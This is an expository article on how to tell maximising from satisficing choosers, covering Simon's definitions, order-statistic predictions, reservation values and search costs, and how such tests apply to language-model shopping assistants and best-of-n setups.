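# Testing for maximising and satisficing by varying compute, time and the number of options

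## What maximising and satisficing are, and why a single choice cannot tell them apart

Maximising and satisficing are two rules for choosing among options. A maximiser takes the best option it can find by its own standard of value. A satisficer examines options in turn and takes the first whose value reaches a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as a more realistic account of how people and firms decide, and psychologists and ecologists have since used it too. The two rules often lead to the same purchase, move or answer, so a single choice is not enough to show which one a person or a language model follows. One way to find out is to give the chooser more computation, time or options and see whether its choices keep improving.

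### Simon's definitions

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described how much the standard economic account demands of a chooser. The chooser must assign a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs, and know which outcomes follow from each option, or at least how probable they are. He saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in situations of any complexity, and he proposed a much less demanding model. In its simplest form, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a chooser that examines options one after another selects the first satisfactory one.

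Simon's everyday example is the sale of a house. The owner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. A critic might object that a rational owner prefers the larger sum. One of his answers is that the owner may never have both offers at the same time. If buyers come one at a time and the owner has to accept or refuse each offer before hearing the next, an owner who gets the $16,000 offer first takes it and never learns of the other.

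The rule can save a lot of work. Simon tried a version of it on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that there were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations over sixteen moves, eight by each player. He looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, and so had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a companion paper in 1956. Looking back on both papers in his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described a chooser that forms an aspiration about how good an option it should find and stops searching as soon as it finds one that good. A threshold that the chooser simply holds is therefore called an aspiration level. Economists call the threshold a reservation value if the chooser instead derives it from the cost of further searching.

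Simon (1955) suggested that when no option meets the chooser's aspiration level, either the level falls until one does or the chooser looks for options they had not considered. Later writers mostly assume instead that the chooser takes the best option available. Dean (2017), in a set of lecture slides called *Search and Satisficing*, describes a buyer who walks through a car lot with a list of requirements and buys the first car that meets them. If none does, the buyer has inspected every car and goes back for the best one, exactly as a maximiser would. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, therefore treat maximising as the limiting case of satisficing in which no option is good enough. Whether the two rules lead to different behaviour depends on the options available.

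Simon expected a satisficer's threshold, or aspiration level, to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. In the lecture he allowed that, in the long run, this adjustment might even be equivalent to optimal choice with the costs of search taken into account. A threshold that rises as the options improve will produce improving choices too, which makes it harder to identify a satisficer by looking for choices that level off. This is a reason to keep trials independent of one another. That is easier with a language model, which can start every trial from an empty context, than with a person who remembers the last set of offers.

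### A language model with a shopping list

Suppose a user asks a language model to buy the best headphones it can find for under $100, and a shop's search page returns forty listings. Those forty are the menu, the set of options offered in one choice, and the menu's size, n, is 40. A maximising assistant compares all forty and buys the pair it rates highest. A satisficing assistant goes through the listings and buys the first pair with, say, at least 4.5 stars, noise cancelling and delivery within the week. (Simon already allowed for thresholds of this sort, with a separate minimum on each dimension and no exchange rate between them.)

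The assistant's search order is the order in which it considers the listings. It may go down the page or start with a familiar brand. The budget offered is the most compute, time or tool calls that the chooser may use, such as a limit of 100 page views set by the user. If the assistant buys after seven page views, the budget used is seven. When all forty listings arrive in a single prompt, there are no page views or similar steps to count, because any search happens inside the model and an observer sees only the purchase.

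A single purchase is not enough to tell whether the assistant is maximising or satisficing. If it buys the fourth listing, it could be a maximiser that rated that pair above the other thirty-nine, or a satisficer that worked down the page and bought the first pair that was good enough.

### Why more choices do not settle it

Collecting more choices from many different menus helps less than one would expect in distinguishing maximising from satisficing. How it fails depends on whether the search order stays the same.

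For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 6 might value three options, a, b and c, at 7, 9 and 3, and always look at them in that order.

| Menu | What the satisficer does | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | looks at a, which passes | a |
| a, b | looks at a, which passes | a |
| a, c | looks at a, which passes | a |
| b, c | looks at b, which passes | b |

A maximiser that ranks a above b and b above c makes the same four choices. Dean states the general result, that with a fixed search order satisficing and utility maximisation yield the same predictions, and leaves the proof as homework. One proof uses a new ranking, with every option that reaches the threshold at the top, in the order the chooser looks at them, and the rest below, in order of their true value. From any menu, the satisficer takes the option that stands highest in this ranking, as a maximiser with that ranking would.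 An observer who assumes maximisation will therefore predict every choice correctly but wrongly conclude that the chooser prefers a to b, when it values b more and stopped searching before it reached b. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, explain that choosing one option over another conveys a preference when the chooser has complete information, but after an incomplete search it may reflect only that the chooser was unaware of something better.

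If the experimenter knows from some other source that b is worth 9 and a is worth 7, and also knows that the chooser wants as much as it can get, then a choice of a shows that the chooser did not take the best option on the menu. It does not show why. The chooser may have stopped at a, or it may have looked at b and misjudged it.

The search order can vary from one occasion to the next. Aguiar and colleagues work through a three-option menu where a and b are good enough and c is not, as with the values above. Each of the six possible search orders has a given probability.

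| Search order | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/12 | a |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | a |
| c, a, b | 1/8 | a |
| b, a, c | 1/3 | b |
| b, c, a | 1/24 | b |
| c, b, a | 1/4 | b |

The satisficer takes whichever of a and b it meets first. In total across the rows, it chooses a 3/8 of the time, b 5/8 of the time, and never c.

An observer who has only these frequencies could explain them equally well with a different threshold and different search orders. Perhaps all three options are good enough, and the chooser looks first at a three times in eight, first at b five times in eight, and never first at c. Any choices can be explained this way, by assuming that every option is acceptable and that the chooser saw first whatever it ended up taking. Aguiar and colleagues prove that, without some restriction on search orders, satisficing is consistent with every possible set of choice frequencies,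 so fitting the data is then no evidence for it.

This problem does the most harm in practice when choices reverse. If a chooser takes x when y is available, and on another day takes y when x is available, it cannot be a maximiser that has a fixed, strict ranking and considers every option. However, the reversal doesn't prove that it is a satisficer. Caplin and Dean (2008) point out in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data* that the chooser may not have known on the second day that x was available. A change of taste or an error would produce the same reversal.

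Some control over the order in which options are examined makes it possible to rule out satisficing in some cases. Suppose every option in every menu has some chance of being examined first. Aguiar and colleagues show that a satisficer must then sometimes choose each option above its threshold in every menu that contains it, and that if its choice from a menu varies, it varies only among options above the threshold. For example, a chooser that always takes *a* when *a* is available, and splits evenly between *b* and *c* when it is not, cannot be satisficing. The even split would mean that *b* and *c* are both above the threshold, so the chooser should sometimes take *b* over *a* when it examines *b* first.

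Even with this assumption, a maximiser makes exactly the same choices as such a satisficer if it looks at every option, is indifferent among its top few and breaks the tie at random. This possibility is hard to dismiss for language models, which usually sample their outputs at random. Telling the two apart therefore requires more than final choices. Researchers can record the search itself or the chooser's provisional choices along the way, or they can deliberately change the conditions under which the chooser searches.

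### Changing what the chooser has to work with

The test takes the last of these routes. The experimenter increases the chooser's compute, its time or the number of options on the menu, and measures the value of what it picks. A maximiser should keep gaining as long as there are better options it can find. A satisficer should gain only until it can reliably find an option above its threshold. After that it leaves the extra compute, time or options unused, and the curve of quality against the quantity being varied reaches a plateau, where further increases bring no measurable gain.

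In the headphone example, the experimenter might increase the number of listings from 40 to 400 and the page-view limit from 100 to 1,000. If the new listings are of about the same quality as the old ones, a satisficing assistant that used to buy after about seven page views will still buy after about seven. A maximising assistant would open the new listings and would sometimes find one better than any of the original 40.

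A chooser whose results level off may not be a satisficer, for four reasons. First, a maximiser whose utility falls with each option it examines also stops at a threshold. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, note that including the burden of computation in the chooser's utility leads back to the standard maximisation problem. Second, if a verifier, which scores or checks answers so that a program can select one, makes mistakes, a longer search may find answers that score higher but are no better. Third, gains may continue too slowly for the experimenter to notice. Fourth, a chooser that cannot find or recognise a better option will stop improving even if it never judged an option good enough.

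### Naming the chooser

The experimenter first has to say what is doing the choosing. Even when the chooser is a person, Simon argued, the modeller has to decide which limits belong to the chooser and which to its environment. He warned that some of the environment may be inside the chooser's own body, since a limit on computing capacity constrains the choice just as an outside circumstance does.

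With language models, we have to decide whether we are testing the model alone or the model together with the program that runs it, because a model often works inside a program that calls it many times. In best-of-n, for example, a program draws n answers from the model and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. The model and the program together maximise the verifier's score over those n answers, even if the model settles for the first passable idea when writing each one. A different program might draw answers until one passes a set of software tests and then stop. That combination satisfices, however hard the model works on each attempt. A curve from either arrangement describes the combination, and the model's own rule might be the opposite one.

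An observer who is confused about which system is the chooser can also see early stopping where there is none. Suppose the software around the shopping assistant passes on only the first ten of the forty listings, and the model compares all ten and buys the best. An observer who thinks the menu is all forty listings may call the buyer a satisficer because it never looks at the last thirty. In Simon's terms, the options considered are fewer than the options available, but the software would have cut the list at ten however good those listings were. The model itself had a menu of ten and chose as a maximiser would.

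The experimenter also has to vary the budget of the chooser being tested. If the number of sampled answers rises from 64 to 640 and the length limit on each answer stays the same, the model and the procedure that selects among its answers together have ten times the budget, but the model has no more budget for each answer.

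## What each rule predicts as the number of options grows

Suppose an experimenter offers a chooser menus of 5, 10, 40 and 400 options. To predict how much better its choices should become, we need a model of where the options come from. In the simplest model, each option's value is an independent random draw from the same distribution, the options appear in random order, and the chooser sees every value without error. A page of headphones fits this model only roughly. For instance, if two sellers list each pair, forty listings amount to twenty draws.

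### The maximiser's curve

Let F(x) be the probability that a single option is worth x or less. The best of n options is worth x or less only if all n are. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is F(x)<sup>n</sup>, and the maximiser's whole curve follows from that expression.

The easiest case has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(x) = x. The best of n options is worth more than x with probability 1 − x<sup>n</sup>. For a quantity that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve of that probability. Here that area is n/(n + 1). This matches the geometry, because n random points cut the interval into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n + 1), and the highest point lies one gap below the top. The best of 9 options is worth 0.9 on average, and the best of 99 is worth 0.99. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2018) applies this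 result and others like it to the question of how many candidates a hiring committee should interview.

The same area argument shows that, under any distribution, going from n options to n + 1 raises the expected best by the area under F(x)<sup>n</sup>(1 − F(x)). That area is positive as long as a better option is still possible, and it shrinks with every option added. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) likewise reports that a larger n brings a higher expected reward in best-of-n sampling from language models, with diminishing returns. A maximiser's curve should therefore flatten, so flattening alone is not evidence of satisficing.

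How quickly the curve flattens depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how fast very good options become rare. Suppose n options have independent exponential values with rate λ. The lowest value averages 1/(nλ). When an exponential value exceeds some level, the excess has the same distribution as the original value. The other n − 1 values therefore exceed the lowest by independent exponential amounts with rate λ, so the second lowest is higher by 1/((n − 1)λ) on average, and so on up to the best, which adds a final 1/λ. The expected best is the sum of these steps, (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/λ. The harmonic sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of n, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69/λ on all but the smallest menus. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021), in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*, give the same logarithmic growth for any distribution with an exponential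 upper tail, regardless of its lower part.

Normal values have no such simple formula, but a rough argument gives the rate. The chance that a normal value lies more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e<sup>−z²/2</sup>. The best of n draws should lie near the point where this chance is about 1/n, which is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. (Skufca and ben-Avraham print the rate as 2√(ln n), which is too large by a factor of √2.) The approximation is poor for menus of ordinary size. It gives 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72 at n = 10, 100 and 1,000, when the true values are 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) includes a correction term that lowers the figures to 1.36, 2.37 and 3.12, which are slightly too low. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard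 deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a better formula for practical use, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, which comes within 0.01 of the true value at all three sizes.

Pareto values behave quite differently. Here the chance of exceeding x is x<sup>−α</sup> for x above 1, so that very large values are rare but not negligible. The expected best grows as a power of n, roughly Γ(1 − 1/α) × n<sup>1/α</sup>, where Γ is the gamma function, a fixed number once we know α. With α = 2 it grows as the square root of n, and a menu a hundred times larger has a best option worth about ten times as much. (If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite and there is no curve to draw.)

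| Distribution of values | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

These cases represent most of what an experimenter will meet. Yano and colleagues cite a classical theorem that the best of many draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three types of distribution: one for values with an upper bound, one for light tails such as the normal, and one for heavy tails such as the Pareto. In the first row of the table, the maximiser has almost nothing left to gain after a hundred options. The value a maximiser obtains therefore also levels off when values have an upper limit, as star ratings do, and an experimenter who looked only for a plateau would mistake the maximiser for a satisficer.

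There is some evidence that the normal row of the table applies to language models. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a small Llama model complete partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, 5,000 times each, and scored the results with a reward model. The bulk of the scores was irregularly distributed, but the upper tail was close to a normal curve, and they report the same pattern for other prompts and models. They therefore predict the expected best score of N samples as μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the figure in the normal row. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal curve fitted to the tail, which may differ from those of all the scores. If this pattern holds generally, best-of-n scores should keep rising slowly across any number of samples that anyone is likely to test, whether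 or not the answers improve.

In every row, the proportional increase in menu size is what matters. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022), which designs procedures for finding the single largest reward, assumes that adding a comparatively small batch of draws to a long series raises the expected best by a vanishing amount, and notes that nearly all distributions met in practice satisfy this. If option values are normally distributed, going from 1,000 options to 1,010 raises the expected best by about 0.003 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 0.6. Menu sizes of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 are therefore much more informative than sizes of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80.

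### The satisficer's curve

Let p be the chance that an option reaches the satisficer's threshold, and let q = 1 − p. The chance that a menu of n options contains nothing acceptable is q<sup>n</sup>.

When the menu contains an acceptable option, the satisficer's choice is a random draw from the acceptable ones. The satisficer rejects earlier options only because they are unacceptable, and those rejections carry no information about how good the first acceptable option will be. The average value of the choice is therefore the mean value of the acceptable options.

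When nothing is acceptable, we again assume that the satisficer goes back for the best option, like the car buyer in Dean's lecture. Its expected value is then the expected best of n unacceptable options. Putting the two cases together:

expected value = (1 − q<sup>n</sup>) × (mean of acceptable options) + q<sup>n</sup> × (expected best of n unacceptable options)

As n grows, q<sup>n</sup> goes to zero and the satisficer's curve approaches the mean value of the acceptable options, whatever the tail of the distribution. This holds even for Pareto-distributed values, where the maximiser's curve keeps rising.

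For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.8, then p = 0.2 and q = 0.8. Acceptable options lie between 0.8 and 1 and average 0.9. Unacceptable ones lie between 0 and 0.8, so the best of n of them averages 0.8 × n/(n + 1). At n = 5, the chance of finding nothing acceptable is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 0.328, and a satisficer's expected value is 0.672 × 0.9 + 0.328 × 0.667 = 0.824. A maximiser averages 5/6, or 0.833.

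| n | Satisficer | Maximiser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 0.900 | 0.976 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.090 |

The two rules are hard to tell apart on small menus. On a menu of five, the satisficer finds nothing acceptable about a third of the time and then chooses as a maximiser would. In the remaining cases, usually only one or two options are acceptable, so the first it meets is often the best. An experimenter who gives each chooser its own set of random five-option menus needs about 3,100 choices from each chooser to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in average value at the 5 per cent significance level. With forty options per menu, fewer than ten choices from each are enough.

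The assumption about what a satisficer does when it finds no acceptable option matters most on these small menus. If the satisficer took the last option it looked at instead of going back for the best, it would average 0.736 at n = 5 and 0.846 at n = 10, and the two rules would be much easier to tell apart. By n = 40 the assumption makes no visible difference, because the satisficer almost always finds something acceptable.

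The menu size needed to tell the two rules apart depends on p, the share of options that are acceptable. A satisficer has a 90 per cent chance of finding an acceptable option once n is about 2.3/p, which is about 10 options here but about 230 if only one option in a hundred is acceptable. With uniform values and a threshold of 0.99, the options chosen by the two rules at n = 40 differ in value by only about 0.0001 on average. If a chooser is still improving at forty options, an experimenter can therefore rule out satisficing with a low threshold, but learns very little about whether the chooser is maximising or satisficing with a high threshold.

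The upper tail of the values also affects the maximiser's lead over the satisficer. If the threshold makes the top fifth of options acceptable, the lead at n = 40, measured in standard deviations of the values, is 0.26 with uniform values, 0.76 with normal values and 1.67 with exponential values. An experimenter who can set the values should therefore give them a long upper tail. This also avoids the problem with bounded values, because the maximiser's curve then has no nearby upper limit.

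A satisficer and a maximiser can also reach the same average value. The satisficer in the worked case settles at 0.9, and so does a maximiser that looks at nine random options and ignores the rest, since 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. *Mate choice strategies in a spatially-explicit model environment* reports simulations of animal mate choice in which some settings of a best-of-n rule and of a minimum-threshold rule led to identical outcomes. Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice decisions by searchers*, likewise conclude that the predictions of the two models are hard to tell apart empirically. In the uniform example, the satisficer looks at 1/p = 5 options on average and the maximiser always looks at nine, but an experimenter who sees only the choices cannot tell how many options each one looked at.

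### How often the chooser takes the best option

The share of menus from which the chooser takes the best option is a sharper statistic. For a maximiser that makes no errors, this share is 1 at every menu size.

For a satisficer, suppose a menu happens to contain k acceptable options. In a random order each of them is equally likely to come first, so the satisficer takes the best with probability 1/k. If k is 0, it goes back and takes the best for certain. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

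P(best) = q<sup>n</sup> + the sum over k from 1 to n of (1/k) × P(exactly k options are acceptable)

where the probability of exactly k acceptable options is the ordinary binomial one. On a large menu k is usually close to np, and the whole expression is roughly 1/(np).

With p = 0.2, the satisficer takes the best option 86 per cent of the time at n = 5, 62 per cent at n = 10, 33 per cent at n = 20, 14 per cent at n = 40 and 5 per cent at n = 100. At n = 40 the approximation gives 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, which is slightly low because menus with few acceptable options raise the average of 1/k by more than menus with many lower it. Between 20 and 100 options, the average value of the satisficer's choices barely changes, while the rate at which it takes the best option falls by a factor of six.

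The rate of choosing the best option depends on the distribution of values only through p, so for a given p it is the same for uniform, normal and Pareto values. To measure it, the experimenter needs to know only which option is best. The rate also distinguishes the satisficer from the maximiser that looks at nine options. With forty options, the maximiser picks the best whenever it is among the nine, which happens 22.5 per cent of the time (9/40), compared with 14 per cent for the satisficer.

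We can also test the satisficing account by comparing the chooser's average with how often it takes the best option. If values are uniform and the average settles at 0.9, the threshold should be 0.8, because the midpoint between 0.8 and 1 is 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 implies p = 0.2, so the chooser should take the best of forty about 14 per cent of the time. If the observed rate is far from that, the chooser is not a satisficer with a fixed threshold and a random search order, even if its curve is flat.

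This test is sharp, but the rate at which an agent picks the best option is sensitive to small mistakes. With uniform values, the best option beats the second best by 1/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.024 at n = 40, so a maximiser that misjudges values by a few hundredths will often take the second best. Its rate will then fall as menus grow, much as a satisficer's does. However, when the maximiser misses the best option, it mostly takes the second or third best, while the satisficer is equally likely to take any option above its threshold, which at n = 40 means roughly the top eight.

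### Building the menus

These predictions can fail for reasons unrelated to the chooser's rule if the larger menus differ from the smaller ones in something besides size. One safeguard is to nest the menus, so that the menu of 20 contains the menu of 10, and the menu of 40 contains both. An unusually good or bad draw of options then affects all the sizes together, and the experimenter can compare individual choices across sizes as well as averages.

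When a menu grows from 10 options to 20, an errorless maximiser switches to a new option half the time, since the best of the 20 is equally likely to be among the old options or the new ones. Otherwise it keeps its earlier choice. The satisficer's behaviour depends on where the new options go. If the experimenter adds them at the end and the satisficer searches from the top, it reaches them only when none of the first ten is acceptable. If each option has a 0.2 chance of being acceptable, it changes its choice about 10 per cent of the time. If the experimenter reshuffles the whole list, the satisficer also takes a new option half the time, but it sometimes switches from one old option to another, which the maximiser never does.

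Nested menus can also reveal choosers that follow neither rule. Aguiar and colleagues show that if the probabilities of search orders are the same for every menu, satisficing is a random utility model, in which the chooser behaves as though it drew a ranking at random and took the top option. In any such model, adding options to a menu cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Suppose a pair of headphones is chosen 10 per cent of the time from a page of twenty and 30 per cent of the time from a page of forty that includes those twenty. Neither errorless maximising nor satisficing with stable search-order probabilities can explain that increase.

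The experimenter also has to know the distribution of values to work out where the maximiser's curve should be, and whether a plateau at 0.9 is the most that anyone could get. The easiest way to know it is to generate options with known values and tell the model what counts as value, such as the lowest total price. If the instructions only ask for "the best" headphones, the model may give battery life more weight than the experimenter did when scoring the options. It will then appear to miss the best option even though it chose the best by its own standard.

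An experimenter who knows the distribution can also shift it. If every value in the uniform example rises by 0.1, so that values run from 0.1 to 1.1, the maximiser's average rises by the full 0.1. A satisficer that keeps its threshold at 0.8 now accepts anything between 0.8 and 1.1, so its plateau rises only from 0.9 to 0.95. Wiegmann (1996), in *Some Distinguishing Features of Models of Search Behavior and Mate Choice*, recommended experiments that alter the quality of the available mates to study which rule an animal follows. But Wiegmann and colleagues show that a searcher that works out its best threshold from the distribution and the cost of looking should raise that threshold by exactly as much as the values rise. Its average would then rise by the full 0.1, like the maximiser's. Similarly, a satisficer whose threshold rises with the size of the menu can keep improving as menus grow.

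The experimenter should report both the absolute value of each choice and its relative rank, meaning its place among the options on that menu. In the uniform example, suppose the menu grows from 40 options to 400. The maximiser's average value rises only from 0.976 to 0.998, which noise could make look like a plateau, but its choice still ranks first every time. The satisficer's average value stays at 0.9 while its choice slips from about fourth or fifth place to about fortieth. Judged by value alone, both might seem to have stopped improving. Rank alone can exaggerate the difference between choosers, since one that always took the fifth-best of 400 options would never take the best but would lose only 0.01 in value.

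## Search costs: when a maximiser also stops at a threshold

So far the maximiser has looked at every option without spending time or money. But opening a listing usually takes one or the other, so a chooser that maximises value minus search costs will often stop before it has seen every option.

The economist George Stigler (1961) built a theory of shopping on this point in *The Economics of Information*. In his example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. The expected lowest price is $2.25 with two visits, $2.125 with three and about $2.06 with four. Each visit saves less than the one before, and the buyer adds visits until the expected saving from another no longer covers its cost. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer makes three.

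Fixing the number of visits in advance wastes money, because if the first seller asks $2, no later seller will charge less. On average, a buyer who stops at the first $2 price makes two visits and spends $2.20 in total, compared with about $2.43 under the three-visit plan.

### The reservation value

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, worked out the rule for a chooser that decides after each look. An unemployed worker pays c for each job offer and knows how offers are distributed. Let r be what the worker can expect from searching further, after paying for the search. The worker should accept any offer worth at least r and reject anything less, so r is also the threshold. If P is the chance that an offer reaches r, the worker needs 1/P offers on average, at a total cost of c/P. Therefore

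r = (mean of the offers worth r or more) − c/P

Multiplying by P and rearranging gives the reservation-value equation:

c = ∫<sub>r</sub><sup>∞</sup> (x − r) f(x) dx

Here f is the probability density of the values. The right-hand side is the expected gain from one more look for a chooser that already holds an option worth r. The gain is x − r if the look finds an option with a value x above r, and zero otherwise. The expected gain shrinks as r rises, so each search cost has exactly one reservation value, and a lower cost gives a higher reservation value. If the search cost is so high that r falls below what the worker gets without a job, the worker does not search at all. McCall used this to explain why some unemployed people stop looking for work.

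The number of options does not appear in the equation. McCall's worker never runs out of offers, so it is not obvious that the same r applies to a menu of forty. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, shows that it does. His chooser pays to open closed boxes with unknown rewards and keeps the best reward it finds. If the boxes are all alike, we can work backwards from the last one:

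- With one box left, the chooser opens it only if the expected gain over its best reward so far exceeds c, which means only if that best reward is below r.
- With two boxes left and a best reward of r or more, the chooser knows that it would not open the last box whatever the next one contained. It is therefore deciding whether to open exactly one box, and we already know that this is not worth the cost.
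- With two boxes left and a best reward below r, opening one box and then stopping is better than stopping now, so the chooser should go on.

The same step extends to any number of boxes. The argument requires that the chooser can go back to an earlier option (recall) and knows the distribution of rewards. If the distribution were unknown, each reward would change what the chooser expects from the remaining boxes.

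### A maximiser and a satisficer with the same threshold

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is the area of a triangle, and the equation becomes

(1 − r)²/2 = c

A search cost of 0.02 per look gives r = 0.8, so the maximiser takes the first option worth 0.8 or more. If it reaches the end of the menu without finding one, it goes back to the best option it saw. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 does the same, so both have the curve worked out earlier for that threshold, at every menu size.

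The two choosers also look at the same number of options, about five on a long menu, so even a complete record of the search would not separate them. (Five looks cost 0.1, so the maximiser's average choice of 0.9 is worth 0.8 after search costs, as the first equation requires.) Varying the menu size alone cannot tell them apart, however many menus are used. The height of the plateau indicates the threshold, but not whether the chooser simply holds it or derived it from the cost of looking.

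### Changing the cost or the values

To separate them, the experimenter can change something that enters the equation. The simplest is the cost. A shopping assistant might receive a score equal to the value of the headphones it buys, minus a stated charge for each listing it opens. On long menus with uniform values, the predictions are:

| Charge per look | Maximiser's threshold | Maximiser's average choice | Maximiser's average looks | Satisficer with a fixed threshold of 0.8 |
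|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.5 | average choice 0.90, 5 looks |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | average choice 0.90, 5 looks |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | average choice 0.90, 5 looks |

An experimenter can best tell a maximiser from a satisficer by first offering an option that falls between their thresholds. At a charge of 0.005, for example, the maximiser passes over an option worth 0.85 and the satisficer takes it.

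The charge has to apply to the next look, since money already spent should make no difference. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company drilling for oil in up to three stages. Each stage is worth 100 or nothing with equal probability and costs 10 to inspect. After two stages, a company that has already paid for access to the third should stop if it holds 80 or more, while one that would still have to pay 10 for access should stop if it holds 60 or more. If both hold 70, the first should drill and the second should stop, although they have the same prospects and have seen the same results.

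Suppose an assistant has a budget of 100 page views. If unused views are worth nothing to it, it loses nothing by viewing another page, so a maximiser should use all 100 unless it finds an option that nothing could beat. If the user gets a refund for unused views, stopping early may be optimal. An experimenter who raises the budget without specifying whether unused views have value won't know what a maximiser should do.

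The reservation value, r, also depends on how the values are distributed. Weitzman found that spreading out the upper end of the distribution raises r, because each look then has more chance of a large gain. For example, we can replace the uniform values with exponential ones that start at about 0.21, which keeps the mean and standard deviation the same. At a cost of 0.02, r rises from 0.8 to 0.98, while a fixed aspiration level stays at 0.8. The satisficer's average choice still rises, from 0.90 to 1.09, because the options above 0.8 are now better. The experimenter should therefore compare accepted and rejected values, since the average choice rises for both the maximiser and the satisficer.

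Changes at the lower end have no such effect. If every option worth less than 0.5 becomes worthless, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.375, but the threshold r stays at 0.8 because the chooser would have rejected those options anyway. A chooser whose threshold does fall may be judging options against the average.

### Thresholds that change during the search

McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain in *Search* that the optimal threshold is constant because a chooser that rejects an option is in the same position as before. If its position changes, its threshold should usually change too.

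One reason a threshold can change during a search is that the chooser is still learning what is on offer. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied a buyer who knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is, and who updates its beliefs after every quotation. After a run of high prices, this buyer generally becomes willing to accept prices it would have refused earlier, and after some finite number of visits it will accept any price. Experimenters have looked for whether people also become less selective as they search.

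Uncertainty about the distribution of options also gives the chooser a reason to hold out at first. Kohn and Shavell (1974), in *The Theory of Search*, prove that the threshold is at least as high when the distribution is uncertain as when it is known, because under uncertainty each look also gives information about what later looks may find. Learning can even make a chooser reject a better option than one it would have accepted. In their example, either every option is worth 1, or nearly all are worth 3 and one in 10,000 is worth 2. A chooser that first sees a 1 should stop, because every other option is also worth 1. If it first sees a 2, it should continue, because the next option is almost certainly a 3. An experimenter who saw only these two decisions might well call the chooser irrational. Telling the chooser the distribution in advance avoids this problem, if the chooser believes it.

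A maximiser that can't return to options it has passed up also stops at a threshold, even without search costs. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* gives the standard solution for a known distribution and a fixed number of looks.

The chooser accepts an option only if it is worth more than the expected result of continuing through the remaining options. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the last option is worth 0.5 on average, so the second-to-last is acceptable above 0.5 and the one before it above 0.625. The threshold for the first option is 0.85 when there are ten options and 0.955 when there are forty. As *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* notes, Moser showed in 1956 that the expected result with n options approaches the maximum of 1 as n grows, with a gap of roughly 2/n.

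Varying the menu size again helps distinguish a maximiser from a satisficer when looks are free and the chooser cannot return to an earlier option. The maximiser averages 0.861 on menus of ten and 0.956 on menus of forty, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 levels off at 0.9 as menus grow.

A deadline works the same way when offers arrive at random times and lapse if refused, as in Simon's example of the house sale. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, shows that the optimal policy for this version follows from a simple differential equation. If offers are uniform and an unsold house is worth nothing, a seller who expects s more offers before the deadline should accept anything above s/(s + 2). This threshold is 0.8 when the seller expects eight more offers and 0.5 when the seller expects two. But if the chooser can return to earlier options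 and the remaining ones are all alike, Weitzman's argument still applies, and a limit on the number of looks does not change the threshold.

Even with recall, the threshold falls during the search if the chooser can see beforehand how the options differ. Each kind of option then has its own reservation value, and Weitzman's chooser opens the kind with the highest reservation value first. As those options run out, it accepts a lower value. An assistant that can see brands and prices before it opens any listing is in this position, so the test is cleaner if the listings look alike from outside.

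A chooser with a falling threshold may go back to an option it passed over even if others are still unopened, whereas a chooser with a constant threshold goes back only after it has seen the whole menu.

### Is satisficing just optimisation with the costs counted?

Since the two rules can coincide exactly, some economists doubt that satisficing is a separate rule. They think a satisficer is a maximiser whose search costs the observer has left out. Simon's house owner, for example, may have judged that waiting would cost more than it was likely to bring in.

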